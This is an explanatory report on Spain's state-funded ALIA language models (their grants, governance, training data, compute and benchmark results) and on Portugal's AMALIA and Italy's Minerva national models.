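# Spain's ALIA language models and the national AI models of Portugal and Italy

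## How Spain came to fund ALIA, and who leads it

The Spanish government funds ALIA, a family of large language models built by researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC). BSC is a public consortium of the Spanish state, the Catalan government and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia. It runs MareNostrum 5, the supercomputer on which the researchers train the models. Their main model covers 35 European languages, with extra weight on Spanish and on Catalan (called Valencian in Valencia), Basque and Galician, which share official status with Spanish in their own regions. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez presented the first models in January 2025.

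A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to write, translate and answer questions. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learns, to improve its predictions. ALIA-40B, the main model of the family, has about 40 billion parameters. Training on plain text produces a base model, which can only continue the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. To make an instruction-tuned model, which people can talk to, developers train the base model further on examples of requests and good answers. Some developers keep the parameters secret, but BSC and others release models with open weights, which means that anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own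 computers.

American and Chinese companies already offer models that write good Spanish, so the case for government funding is less obvious. BOE's *Resolución de 3 de junio de 2025* (2025), an agreement between BSC and four universities published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, the state's official gazette, gives the official reasons. The signatories want Spanish and the co-official languages to make up a larger share of the text that models learn from, and they expect this to bring more transparency and "technological sovereignty". Sovereign AI here means models and computers that a state or its public bodies control, so that the country depends less on foreign companies. The signatories also expect Spanish firms to adopt AI faster once the state administration uses it. Cristian Canton, BSC's associate director, gave a more cultural reason in Ara's *Cristian Canton*, an interview from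 June 2025. He argued that Catalans and other Europeans should have AI that learns from data they have chosen and that represents their values.

The language argument is much stronger for Basque and Galician than for Spanish. Spanish has hundreds of millions of speakers, so companies have a commercial reason to serve them well. Basque and Galician are small markets, and perhaps nobody will collect text in them unless a public body pays for it. The sovereignty argument applies equally to all the languages, but a national model provides only part of that sovereignty. Canton told Ara that he wants Europe to have its own chips because the whole world depends heavily on a few large chip manufacturers.

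### From a language plan to a launch

*ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (Barcelona Supercomputing Center, 2025) traces the project back to a Language Technologies Plan of 2019. On 23 July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, the government launched its National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, in which Measure 14 was meant to advance the language plan. According to the June 2025 agreement in the BOE, the aim was research and industrial development in language processing, machine translation and conversational systems, in Spanish and the co-official languages.

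The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) credits two programmes, AINA and ILENIA, with laying the foundations for ALIA. The Catalan government promoted AINA, and the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), the part of the Spanish government that directs ALIA, promoted ILENIA. BSC had also built a model with 7 billion parameters, which it describes as the first developed from scratch in Spain. A cheaper alternative would have been continued pre-training, in which developers train an existing base model on more text.

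The money came from the recovery funds that the EU set up for its member states after the pandemic. In April 2021 the Spanish government presented its plan for spending its share, with the AI strategy as one of the reforms. This gave the language plan a budget but also tied it to the EU's schedule, which later caused trouble.

On 14 May 2024 the cabinet approved a second strategy, the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024, with ALIA as one of its main pillars. According to BOE's *Resolución de 18 de mayo de 2026* (2026), the strategy argued that computing capacity and generative AI had advanced rapidly since 2020 and that the state administration should adopt the technology faster.

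Sánchez launched ALIA on Monday 20 January 2025. He named two first uses, a chatbot for the tax agency and a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure early, according to El Periódico de Ceuta. At the same event he promised 150 million euros, separate from ALIA's budget, to help Spanish companies adopt AI, including 20 million for 500 projects in small and medium-sized firms. BSC published ALIA-40B with the announcement, before its researchers had finished training it. Mateo Valero, BSC's director, said the languages of Spain made up 20% of the training text, and that ALIA therefore reflected the country's linguistic and cultural reality better than any other AI system.

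### What the state has paid

Public money covers the whole project, by BSC's account. How much money is harder to establish, because the published figures describe different things.

The clearest figure is a grant of 8,430,605.74 euros, which SEDIA authorised on 19 August 2024. Under its terms, the Ministry for Digital Transformation is responsible for the project and BSC carries it out as the ministry's instrument, although BSC belongs administratively to the Ministry of Science. The grant pays for a collection of high-quality text in Spanish and the co-official languages, further work on the language models, and a public framework for evaluating them. It also pays for a secure platform where teams can train models before any commercial use, and for a network of technical teams around the country.

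BSC shares the work with the universities of the Basque Country, Santiago de Compostela, Alicante and Jaén. The partners signed their agreement on 2 June 2025, more than nine months after SEDIA had authorised the grant. The universities contribute basic research, while BSC coordinates and does the work that needs a supercomputer. BOE's *Resolución de 27 de marzo de 2026* (2026) contains the division of the money and a list of what each partner owes. Each has its own language for the translation data and its own subjects for the specialised text:

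| Partner | Euros | Main language | Specialised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSC | 2,056,600 | Spanish and Catalan | Law, science |
| University of the Basque Country | 1,402,000 | Basque | News, law and administration, science |
| University of Santiago de Compostela | 1,402,000 | Galician | News, culture, law and administration |
| University of Alicante | 1,402,000 | Valencian | Tourism, intellectual property |
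| University of Jaén | 1,402,000 | Spanish | Law and administration, heritage and culture, biomedicine |

The partners' shares add up to 7,664,600 euros, which is 766,005.74 euros less than the grant. Across the partners, staff account for 5,436,000 euros and subcontractors for 1,864,000; the rest goes to travel and publicity. The budget has no line for time on MareNostrum 5. Computing is usually one of the biggest expenses for a large language model, so this budget is a much better guide to the cost of people and data than to the full cost of a model.

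A second and much larger grant followed on 17 December 2024, when SEDIA authorised 40,369,050.15 euros for BSC. It pays for more supercomputing capacity, the language plan, and support for companies that want to use language technology, so the total of the two grants, some 48.8 million euros, is not the price of ALIA. According to the May 2026 agreement in the BOE, 11,850,000 euros of the December grant go to company support, through teams that help firms use BSC's "AI factory", a service that offers computing time and technical advice. Of that sum, 2,133,762 euros pay for regional support points at eight institutions, among them the universities of Málaga, Zaragoza and Valencia. The preamble to the agreement does not divide the remaining 28.5 million between supercomputing and the language plan.

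At the launch, Sánchez spoke of an initial investment of 10.1 million euros. El Periódico de Ceuta reported that the digital ministry had announced this investment the previous May, under its then minister, José Luis Escrivá. The figure predates both grants, and is about 1.7 million euros more than the August one and far less than the December one. It may have been an early estimate of the August grant, or it may have included money from another budget line. The newspaper gives no breakdown, and the figures cannot be reconciled.

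BSC said on 21 January 2025 that ALIA-40B had been in training for more than eight months. Training must therefore have started by May 2024, three months before SEDIA authorised the first of the two grants, so another budget probably paid for the early work. This means that none of the three figures is the cost of ALIA-40B. MareNostrum 5 is a separate expense, and the grants contribute to it only through whatever part of the December money goes to supercomputing.

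### After the recovery funds

The university agreement originally required the partners to finish in the first quarter of 2026. Most of their tasks began when the gazette published the agreement on 14 June 2025, which left them about nine months for work that ranged from speech recordings to small specialised models.

The partners got extra time after Spain revised its recovery plan in response to advice from the European Commission. On 4 June 2025 the Commission had advised governments to keep in their plans only what they could be sure of completing before 31 August 2026. SEDIA changed the terms of the grant on 9 March 2026, and on 25 March, six days before the old deadline, the partners signed an extension to 30 June. There was little room for a later date, because Spain had committed to finishing the measures of its AI strategy that month as a condition of the EU money. The partners also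 had to upload their supporting documents by 30 June.

The extension left the size of the grant unchanged but altered what the partners could charge to it. SEDIA refused to accept indirect costs, and the partners moved those amounts into wages or, at Santiago, partly into subcontracting. They had to deliver many results by the end of June, including text and speech collections for all the languages of Spain, speech synthesisers for Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician, and new test sets for evaluating models.

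On 28 April 2026, nine weeks before the money ran out, María González Veracruz, the state secretary who heads SEDIA, met Senén Barro, who directs CiTIUS, the University of Santiago's research centre for intelligent technologies. She told him that the Galician work was guaranteed to continue. She planned to bring in new state funds and asked the Galician government to contribute too, as she said every other region with its own language had done. Praza Pública's *O Estado garante máis fondos* (2026) puts the state's support for the Galician work so far at 3.4 million euros, more than double the 1,402,000 in the gazette. The two sums most likely cover different periods. The article refers to three years of work, and the university agreement was less than a year old, so the larger sum probably includes earlier programmes such as ILENIA.

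It is unclear what has paid for ALIA since 1 July 2026. González Veracruz's promise concerned Galician, and a promise is less firm than a grant published in the gazette. On 21 September Sánchez announced a new programme, Plan IA360, which La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360* (2026) presents as a road map of concrete actions for the following twelve months. The plan may include money for ALIA, but this is unconfirmed. BSC also has its own annual budget within the general state budget, which may be enough to keep a core of researchers at work.

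One new source of money is certain, but it is small and only partly for language. The EU is providing 3 million euros for a network, led by BSC, that links supercomputing resources in Europe and Latin America, the news agency EFE reported on 3 November in ABC Color's *UE y Latinoamérica conectan sus recursos de supercomputación para impulsar la IA* (2026). The partners want to advance AI in Spanish and Portuguese. Their projects include language models as well as simulations of earthquakes and of how climate change will affect coffee.

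### Who is in charge in December 2026

The Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service, where Óscar López succeeded Escrivá, is politically responsible for ALIA. López also leads the Socialist party in Madrid and is its candidate there. In September 2026 he said he would combine this with the ministry for as long as Sánchez saw fit (The Objective, *López compaginará ministerio y candidatura a Madrid «hasta que lo considere» Sánchez*, 2026). He was still minister on 22 October, when he spoke at an industry forum on digital skills (Europa Press, *López participa en el Foro Alianza por el Desarrollo del Talento Digital*, 2026). González Veracruz works under him and is the official closest to the project. Two months after her promise on Galician, she defended AI at a technology summit as a way to widen rights and make the economy more competitive (Muñoz-Gallego, *González Veracruz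 impulsa la IA como clave para derechos y competitividad*, 2026).

López and González Veracruz are unlikely to stay in office much longer. In the general election of 29 November 2026, the Socialists fell to 115 seats and Sánchez lost the premiership, as Cabrera (2026) reported that night in *Sánchez pierde la presidencia del Gobierno tras caer el PSOE*. He resigned as party leader the next day, according to Europa Press' *Dimite Pedro Sánchez como líder del PSOE* (2026), but remains acting prime minister. RTVE's *¿Qué competencias tiene el Gobierno en funciones?* (2026) explains that a caretaker government has limited powers. Unless they have left in the meantime, López and González Veracruz are caretakers too. Pastor (2026) writes in *Qué pasa después de las elecciones del 29N* that the new parliament meets on 23 December and that the date of a handover depends on the parties reaching a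 deal.

The next Spanish government must decide whether to keep a separate digital ministry. El Español's *La élite europea en política digital* (2026) counts only six such ministries among the sixteen most influential countries in Europe. The decision matters more for ALIA than who holds the posts, because the body that directs the project and has signed its grants is part of that ministry.

BSC is better protected from elections, because the state shares control of it with the Catalan government and a university. Its governing board renewed Valero's appointment as director in February 2025, and he was signing agreements in that role in May 2026. His field is supercomputing, and according to Ara he has often said he dreams of making Barcelona a city of chip design.

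The AI expertise in the top management came with Canton. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC appoints Cristian Canton as associate director* (2025) describes his career. BSC named him associate director in June 2025 to replace Josep M. Martorell, who had held the post since 2016. Canton comes from Terrassa, near Barcelona, took a doctorate in computer vision at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, and worked at Microsoft Research before joining Facebook in 2016. There he first dealt with harmful content and misinformation. In 2020 he set up a "red team", which attacks its own company's AI systems to find their weaknesses. From 2021 he led responsible AI at Meta, Facebook's parent company, where he worked on the safety of the Llama language models.

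Canton arrived with a plan to reorganise the whole of BSC as an AI centre. More than 320 of its over 1,300 staff were researchers on AI projects, but he told Ara that the work was fragmented among the centre's research areas and that teams risked duplicating each other's efforts. His first large step is an AI Institute, which he announced in Ara's *The BSC creates a specialized institute to transfer and aggregate AI advances*. The institute is to give the centre's work in life sciences, earth sciences, computer science and engineering a common base in AI.

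## How ALIA-40B was trained, how well it performs and who uses it

BSC's language team originally designed ALIA-40B as the largest of three models called Salamandra. *Salamandra Technical Report* (Gonzalez-Agirre, Pàmies, Llop and colleagues, 2025) gives their sizes as roughly 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters. The team meant the smallest for ordinary computers, the 7-billion model as a compromise between cost and quality, and the largest for work where quality matters most. BSC published the largest as ALIA-40B when Sánchez launched the project, but has kept Salamandra as a code name for models in development. The family also includes speech and translation models, according to datos.gob.es' *First AI language models available in the four official languages*.

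BSC finished training the two small models first. The 2-billion-parameter model took 36 days on 256 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training, and the 7-billion-parameter model took 49 days on 512. BSC trained both on 12.9 trillion tokens, considerably more than it has used for ALIA-40B.

### The training text

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) collected the text between April 2023 and April 2024, so the base model probably knows little about later events. Besides the 35 European languages, the text includes code in 92 programming languages. More than half of the text comes from Colossal OSCAR, a filtered collection of web pages, according to BSC's *ALIA-40b Model Card*, the base model's technical description. The rest includes educational web pages, Wikipedia, film subtitles, EU law, parliamentary debates and Spanish court orders.

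For most sources other than Colossal OSCAR, a program gave each document a quality score between 0 and 1, and the team kept only those above 0.8. For three specialised Spanish collections, on biomedicine, science and law, the threshold was 0.2. The team may have set it lower because good specialised text in Spanish is scarcer than general web text.

The team also doubled the chance that a document in Spanish, Catalan, Basque or Galician would enter the training mix, and halved it for computer code. (BSC's documents are inconsistent on whether the team halved English too.) After this adjustment, Spanish made up 16.12% of the data, Catalan 1.97%, Galician 0.31% and Basque 0.24%. Together that is 18.64%, close to the 20% that Valero gave at the launch, while English made up 39.31%. Doubling adds no new text, because the model only trains on the same pages more often. Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues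 count only about 5 billion Basque words, even after doubling, in a mix of 2.25 trillion.

Basque gained more clearly from how the team built the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer trained mostly on English tends to split Basque words into many small pieces, which makes Basque slower and more expensive to process. BSC trained its tokenizer on equal amounts of text in every language. This greatly reduced the number of tokens per word in Basque and raised it only slightly in Spanish and English.

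### Tokens, processors and operations

The finished ALIA-40B base model was trained on 9.37 trillion tokens, though totals of 6.9 and 9.83 trillion also circulate. The training steps that BSC lists add up to 9.37 trillion. The team began with 1.6 passes through a mix of 2.4 trillion tokens, or 3.84 trillion in total. They then changed some of the sources and made two passes through a mix of 2.68 trillion, which added 5.36 trillion. In a final phase they used 160 billion tokens of higher-quality text, and they used another 6.3 billion to train the model to handle longer documents.

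The highest total, 9.83 trillion tokens, is for the version on which the instruction-tuned models are built. It includes a further 424 billion tokens of continued pre-training and 39 billion for still longer documents, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*, the model card for the June 2026 release. The 6.9 trillion figure most likely dates from the launch, when training was still under way.

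ALIA-40B is a transformer, the standard design for large language models, which passes text through a stack of similar layers. The Salamandra report lists 40 layers, but the model card lists 48. The card must be right, because 48 layers give exactly the published parameter count. Each layer has about 755 million parameters, calculated from the model's published dimensions, and another 4.2 billion parameters convert tokens into numbers and back.

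ALIA-40B is too large to fit on one of MareNostrum 5's GPUs during training, so the team split each copy of the model across eight GPUs and ran many copies at once on different text. The supercomputer has 4,480 Nvidia GPUs. Training used 1,024 or 2,048 of them at a time according to the model card, and sometimes only 512 according to the technical report, because other researchers also needed the machine.

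In February 2025 the team estimated that training would take about 215 days, counting only effective training time. BSC had already said in January that the training had lasted more than eight months. When the run began, MareNostrum 5 was so new that it had not yet opened to other users, and the team had to deal with faulty GPUs, maintenance and performance tests. Once the machine opened, the team also had to wait in a queue for each restart.

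The total amount of computing can be estimated from the size of the model and of its training text. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when training works out how to adjust it. The estimate is therefore:

6 × 40.4 billion parameters × 9.37 trillion tokens ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

With 9.83 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 2.4 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Both estimates are under a quarter of 10^25, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. ALIA-40B is far enough below this threshold that errors in this rough method are unlikely to change the conclusion.

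The same method suggests that ALIA-40B usually trained on fewer than 2,048 GPUs. By this estimate, the 7-billion-parameter model's training ran at about 280 trillion operations per second on each GPU. If ALIA-40B had used 2,048 GPUs for all 215 days, its rate would have been only about 60 trillion. Either it trained mostly on far fewer GPUs, or its training was much less efficient than the smaller model's.

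### The instruction-tuned versions

For most of 2025, ALIA-40B existed only as a base model. The government released an instruction-tuned version on 17 December 2025, almost eleven months after the launch, and announced it in *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA* (2025), published by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation.

BSC made the instruct model in three steps, according to its *ALIA-40b-instruct Model Card*. The first extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, to 163,840 tokens, enough for a whole book. BSC had trained the base model on stretches of 4,096 tokens and later extended its window to 32,768. The second step trained the model on about 478,000 example conversations, and the third on pairs of better and worse answers.

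The model may not use long documents well, even though it has a long context window. Only 480 of the example conversations were long, and BSC generated them with Salamandra-7B, a much weaker model.

By 9 January 2026, BSC had already replaced the first version with a December one, according to hapticpaper's *ALIA-40B Instruct* (2026). The January release was better at following instructions and handling badly written requests. The May release was better at obeying exact constraints and producing structured formats such as JSON, which other programs can read. The June version has better control of long conversations and keeps more reliably to the role a developer gives it.

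BSC trained that June version on 714,000 conversations using 32 GPUs, a tiny fraction of the number the base model needed. Needing so few GPUs helps explain how BSC could publish so many versions in half a year.

According to its published dataset counts, BSC used DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to generate, translate or extend about three quarters of the 714,000 examples. The licence allows this, and it is a cheap way to get examples in Basque and Galician. But it somewhat weakens the sovereignty argument, because a Spanish public model has learned how to answer people largely from a Chinese one.

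The newest version, ALIA-40b-fc, dates from the summer of 2026 and can request outside tools, such as a database search. The ordinary June model cannot. BSC states that the June model also cannot carry out multi-step tasks on its own, and that its reasoning and mathematics are unreliable.

### Results in BSC's own tests

The launch announcement, reprinted in AIwire's *ALIA Project Taps MareNostrum 5 to Build Europe’s Largest Public AI Model* (2025), promoted the model by its size. Size has helped it less than one might expect. The only broad comparison with rivals that BSC made is in the Salamandra report of February 2025, where Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues tested an unfinished ALIA-40B against models with at most 9 billion parameters. The strongest rival was usually Google's Gemma 2 9B. A selection of the results, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as a second rival:

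| Test | Language | ALIA-40B, unfinished | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a story's ending (XStoryCloze) | Spanish | 78.9 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| Choosing a story's ending (XStoryCloze) | Basque | 70.8 | 62.4 | 56.9 |
| General knowledge (EusTrivia) | Basque | 63.6 | 52.3 | 44.0 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | Spanish | 74.9 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | Galician | 75.7 | 86.3 | 80.9 |
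| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | Basque | 70.3 | 80.8 | 61.6 |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | Spanish | 12 | 27 | 12 |
| Translation (FLORES) | Catalan | 33.0 | 30.8 | 27.9 |

The translation scores measure overlap with a human translation; the others are percentages of correct answers. ALIA-40B did best where BSC had made a special effort, especially in Basque, and it also led in translation. In Spanish, where commercial developers have plenty of text, it led by only two points on stories. On reading comprehension, it scored lower than a model less than a quarter of its size in every language tested. The team attributed its poor mathematics results to a lack of specialised training.

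Finishing the training improved scores mainly in Basque. The score on a set of Basque exam questions rose from 55.1 to 61.5, and on general knowledge from 63.6 to 67.2, while the score on the Spanish story test rose only from 78.9 to 79.5. The model card for the finished base model lists no scores for competing models.

BSC also doesn't compare the scores of the first instruction-tuned version with those of other models. That version scored 81.7% on reading comprehension in Spanish, 81.2% in both Catalan and Galician, and 79.2% in Basque. In the 2025 report, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 90.0% in Spanish, 90.2% in Catalan, 89.3% in Galician and 81.1% in Basque, where it was only 1.9 points ahead of ALIA. Some of the gap may be because Gemma was given five solved examples before each question and ALIA was given none.

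The same version solved 40% of the mathematics problems in English, 29.2% in Spanish and only 11.6% in Basque. Giving a small language extra weight in the training text is evidently not enough to transfer a skill to it from English.

BSC used different tests for the June 2026 version, so it is hard to tell how much the model has improved. The new results also depend heavily on the method. When the model had to produce JSON, it scored 62 out of 100 on an automatic benchmark, but only 18 when another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged it on the same set of tasks. Human evaluators gave the model 86 for following instructions, but on just 20 tasks. BSC advises caution with benchmark figures because it believes they do not fully show what the model can do.

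### Results from elsewhere

Other groups have mostly tested the smaller Salamandra models. *La Leaderboard*, published in July 2025, ranks 50 open-weight models by the number of tasks on which each placed in the top ten. The tasks are in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Two versions of Gemma 2 9B led with 43 top-ten places each, followed by Llama 3.1 8B with 41, two larger Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba with 38 and 35, and the European model EuroLLM-9B with 30. Salamandra was also tested but did not reach the top six, although BSC had built it for these languages.

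Portuguese is a less fair test, because BSC gave it no extra weight. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on Portugal's national model, includes Salamandra-7B in its comparisons. Salamandra scored 34.1 on open exam questions, the lowest of the 14 models, against 56.1 for EuroLLM-9B. On a test of European Portuguese usage, it scored 27.4 against EuroLLM's 38.5. On a third test, it scored 42.7, ahead of Apertus-8B, another fully open model, at 28.1 but behind EuroLLM at 70.5.

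The Portuguese figures also show roughly how fast competing models improve. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B scored 56.8 on the exam questions, and Qwen 3-8B, from the next generation, scored 77.3 at almost the same size. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the competing models in BSC's comparison, date from 2024. The best open-weight models of December 2026 are several generations ahead of them, while ALIA-40B still uses essentially the same base model. It is very likely further behind now than it was in early 2025, except perhaps in Basque.

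Softcatalà, an association that promotes Catalan in technology, gives Catalan speakers similar advice. In September 2026 it updated *Models d'intel·ligència artificial en català per a usar en local*, a guide to the open-weight models that work best in Catalan on a personal computer. For a machine with 8 GB of memory, it recommends Qwen3.5 9B first and Google's Gemma 3 4B as an alternative. ALIA-40B is far too large for such a machine, so these recommendations don't reflect on its quality. But Salamandra-7B, when compressed, needs no more memory than the Qwen model, and Softcatalà still preferred the two foreign models.

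BSC's strongest argument for its model is openness. Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues acknowledge that more transparent projects lag behind large corporations' products, but point out that even companies that release their models' weights often keep their data and training recipes secret. BSC publishes its training code and settings, and the licence allows commercial use. However, BSC does not distribute the text it used to train the base model, so outsiders can study the training method but cannot reproduce it exactly.

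This is a good argument for researchers, but it matters less to a company or town hall that just wants a model that answers well in Spanish.

### Downloads, services and pilots

The public figures on use are small. On Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open-weight models, the first instruction-tuned version had 280 downloads in early January 2026, by hapticpaper's count. The page for the June version showed 1,059 downloads in a month, and the page for the base model showed 334. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since one copy can serve a whole organisation and compressed copies have their own pages. Even so, a model popular with developers would normally have far more downloads.

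Hardware is one obstacle, because at full precision the parameters alone take up about 81 GB, more than most single GPUs can hold. A small organisation therefore has to rent equipment or use a compressed copy. Another obstacle is competition from other models. In November 2026, the Instituto Cervantes' *Más de 19.000 modelos abiertos de inteligencia artificial están etiquetados en español* counted more than 19,000 open models with a Spanish label, though many are presumably variants of a few popular ones.

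People can also use ALIA without running it themselves. BSC has a public test chat, which has offered a compressed copy of the December 2025 version with optional web search. BSC asks visitors not to enter personal data or rely on the answers for important decisions. Developers can pay for access through Opper, whose page *ALIA 40B Instruct 2601* lists the January version at $0.30 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. The service runs in the EU but accepts only 66,000 tokens at a time, well under half of the model's full context window. In March 2026, more than 1,000 people joined a public challenge to improve the model, according to *More than 1,000 people collaborate in the challenge to align ALIA* (2026) from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, but that figure doesn't measure everyday use.

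In January 2025, Sánchez named two pilots that were supposed to bring ALIA into everyday use, a chatbot for the tax agency and a tool for detecting heart failure. It remains unclear whether either has gone into regular service. When the ministry released the instruction-tuned model that December, it presented six demonstration centres with applications in legal work, services for citizens, emergency management and news verification. The ministry said they were already improving public services, but this is hard to assess without figures on users, time saved or errors.

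BSC is more cautious than the government about such uses. In the June 2026 card, it describes the model as part of an experimental scientific project, meant for research and development. It offers no guarantee that the model is accurate or fit for commercial or production use, and tells developers not to use it in critical applications without extensive testing. A tax office or clinic that adopts ALIA would therefore have to do much of the checking itself.

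## The national models of Portugal and Italy

The Portuguese government paid a group of universities to develop AMALIA, a model for European Portuguese. Its researchers trained an existing model further, which is cheaper than starting from scratch as BSC did with ALIA. In Italy, researchers at Sapienza University in Rome trained their Minerva models from scratch. But Minerva is a university project, and the Italian government appears to have no official model of its own.

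### How AMALIA came about

The idea developed at a workshop held by the Centre for Responsible AI, a Portuguese consortium also financed partly by recovery funds. In Lusa's *Portugal* (2026), an interview from the day of the release, the centre's chief executive, Paulo Dimas, described his role as bringing partners together. João Magalhães of NOVA University Lisbon and André Martins of Instituto Superior Técnico, who became the leading researchers, attended the workshop. The national science foundation, FCT, and ARTE, the state agency for technological reform, also sent people. The participants agreed that Portugal needed a language model and began trying to convince politicians.

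Portuguese Prime Minister Luís Montenegro announced Amália at the Web Summit, a technology conference, in November 2024, according to Executive Digest's *Amália chega esta quarta-feira* (2026). The name is both an acronym for a "multimodal" language assistant (one that handles more than text) and a tribute to the fado singer Amália Rodrigues.

The team had an internal version on 31 March 2025 and aimed to release a public one by September, according to INESC-ID's *AMALIA, giving voice to Portuguese identity through Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 30 September the researchers presented what they called the base version, although it could already answer questions. They offered it through FCT's platform for education and science and expected to finish the final version in June 2026, according to NOVA FCT's *Amália* (2025). The public release came on 1 July 2026, after about 18 months of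 work. Dimas told Lusa that the project was meeting its deadline, which is fair for the June 2026 target but not for the September 2025 one.

Montenegro presented the model in Lisbon with Fernando Alexandre, the minister of education, science and innovation, and Gonçalo Matias, the minister for state reform. NOVA FCT's *AMALIA* (2026) puts the team at around 60 researchers and the initial funding at 5.5 million euros, drawn from Portugal's share of the recovery funds. Magalhães and David Semedo coordinate NOVA's part. FCT leads the scientific side and ARTE handles the link with public administration, according to *AMALIA* (2026) on the government's digital portal.

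Under a cabinet resolution published on 15 September 2026, ARTE now also finances AMÁLIA, and it runs the project's second phase. The ministers for state reform and for science share political responsibility for this phase. The resolution adds 1.8 million euros (Tek Notícias, *AMÁLIA avança para a próxima fase de desenvolvimento com agentes de IA*, 2026). At the launch, the government had spoken of 1.5 million (Amado, *Governo lança Amália, modelo linguagem aberto de IA para "soberania digital"*, 2026).

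### A European model with more Portuguese

According to the *AMALIA Technical Report*, the team built AMALIA by taking EuroLLM-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model for European languages, and redoing the last phase of its training with a different mix of text, a form of continued pre-training. In INESC TEC's *Portugal's new large language model unveiled*, one of the partners describes AMALIA as "designed from the ground up" for Portugal, which is true of its purpose but not of its training. Project slides published by the Portuguese web archive, Arquivo.pt (2025), present AMALIA as the successor to both EuroLLM and GlórIA, a 1-billion-parameter Portuguese model from 2023.

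The new mix contained about 107 billion tokens. EuroLLM's original mix for this phase supplied 40 billion, and longer documents and code supplied another 60 billion. Only 5.8 billion, about 5% of the total, came from the Portuguese web archive. The team started with 195 terabytes of archived material, removed every site with a Brazilian address, then filtered out adult content, personal data, duplicates and poor text.

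The team used Google's Gemma 3-27B to generate most of the European Portuguese examples that taught the model to follow instructions. They chose it because they found it the best open model for the language. Using it weakens the sovereignty argument, just as BSC's use of DeepSeek does for ALIA. People wrote only a tiny part of the material, including 200 examples by a linguist on features such as idioms and wordplay.

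In the last step the team trained the model on 478,000 pairs of better and worse answers. At first AMALIA wrote 32 answers to each request, and a scoring program picked the best and the worst. Most results improved, but mathematics and instruction following got worse, probably because the program gave higher scores to answers that did not strictly follow the request. The team therefore built the mathematics pairs differently, with good answers from a large Qwen model and bad ones from a very small one.

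All this took little computing. The main run lasted 80 hours on 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the two later steps took 76 and 12 hours on 64 GPUs. The total was about 26,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 600,000 for BSC's Salamandra-7B. RTP's *Modelo de IA Amália vai ter capacidades adicionais para ajudar no atendimento* (2026) names two supercomputers, MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona and Deucalion in Portugal. In the technical report the researchers thank only BSC for computing resources, so Portugal's sovereign model was probably trained mostly on MareNostrum 5.

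### Four new tests for European Portuguese

Most Portuguese tests for language models are machine translations from English, which tend to miss the differences between European and Brazilian Portuguese. The AMALIA team therefore wrote four of its own:

- PT-PT Completions has 70 sentences with a gap, where the model chooses between a European and a Brazilian word, such as "comboios" or "trem" for trains.
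- PT Exams uses questions from the national secondary-school exams of 2006 to 2023, some multiple-choice and some open.
- ALBA has 800 questions by language experts, on subjects from syntax to wordplay.
- P3B3 has 200 conversations that show whether a model really writes European Portuguese when told to.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored ALBA, P3B3 and the open exam questions. The table compares AMALIA after its last training step with the model it came from and two strong rivals:

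| Test | AMALIA | EuroLLM-9B | Qwen 3-8B | Gemma 3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-PT Completions | 67.1 | 58.6 | 28.6 | 21.4 |
| PT Exams, multiple-choice | 68.4 | 55.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| PT Exams, open questions | 66.0 | 56.1 | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| ALBA | 43.6 | 38.5 | 49.8 | 51.1 |
| P3B3 | 95.9 | 70.5 | 18.9 | 88.3 |

AMALIA is clearly better at keeping to European Portuguese. Guessing would score 50% on the completions, and Qwen and Gemma score below that, so they choose Brazilian words more often than European ones. But the test is so short that AMALIA leads EuroLLM by only six sentences. Gemma also does nearly as well as AMALIA on P3B3, where the instructions ask for European Portuguese. A user who mainly wants European Portuguese could therefore get most of the benefit by asking a good foreign model for it.

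AMALIA is behind on questions that test knowledge or reasoning. In a blog post about the technical report, Duarte Carmo praised the work but objected that Qwen 3-8B still beats AMALIA on one of the new tests. This understates Qwen's lead, since it scores higher on both ALBA and the exams. On a translated mathematics test, AMALIA scored 52.4, about the same as EuroLLM's 52.5 and far below Qwen's 77.6. These scores all predate the version released in July.

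Carmo also complained that the tests do not measure what the model knows about Portugal, such as who was president in a given period. This is mostly right. The history and geography exams must cover some of it, but a single score for six school subjects does not show how much. The researchers list Portuguese cultural knowledge among the things they want to improve.

### After the release

Sábado tested AMALIA for its July 2026 article *Os delírios de AMALIA, a IA portuguesa*. The model's answers named the Socialist Pedro Nuno Santos as prime minister and described Montenegro as having won the election but supported a Socialist government. Old training data only partly explains the error. RTP reported that the model's knowledge runs to 2023, when António Costa was prime minister, and Santos has never held the post. Sábado also reported that the government had to pay 20,000 euros to use the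 name AMALIA.

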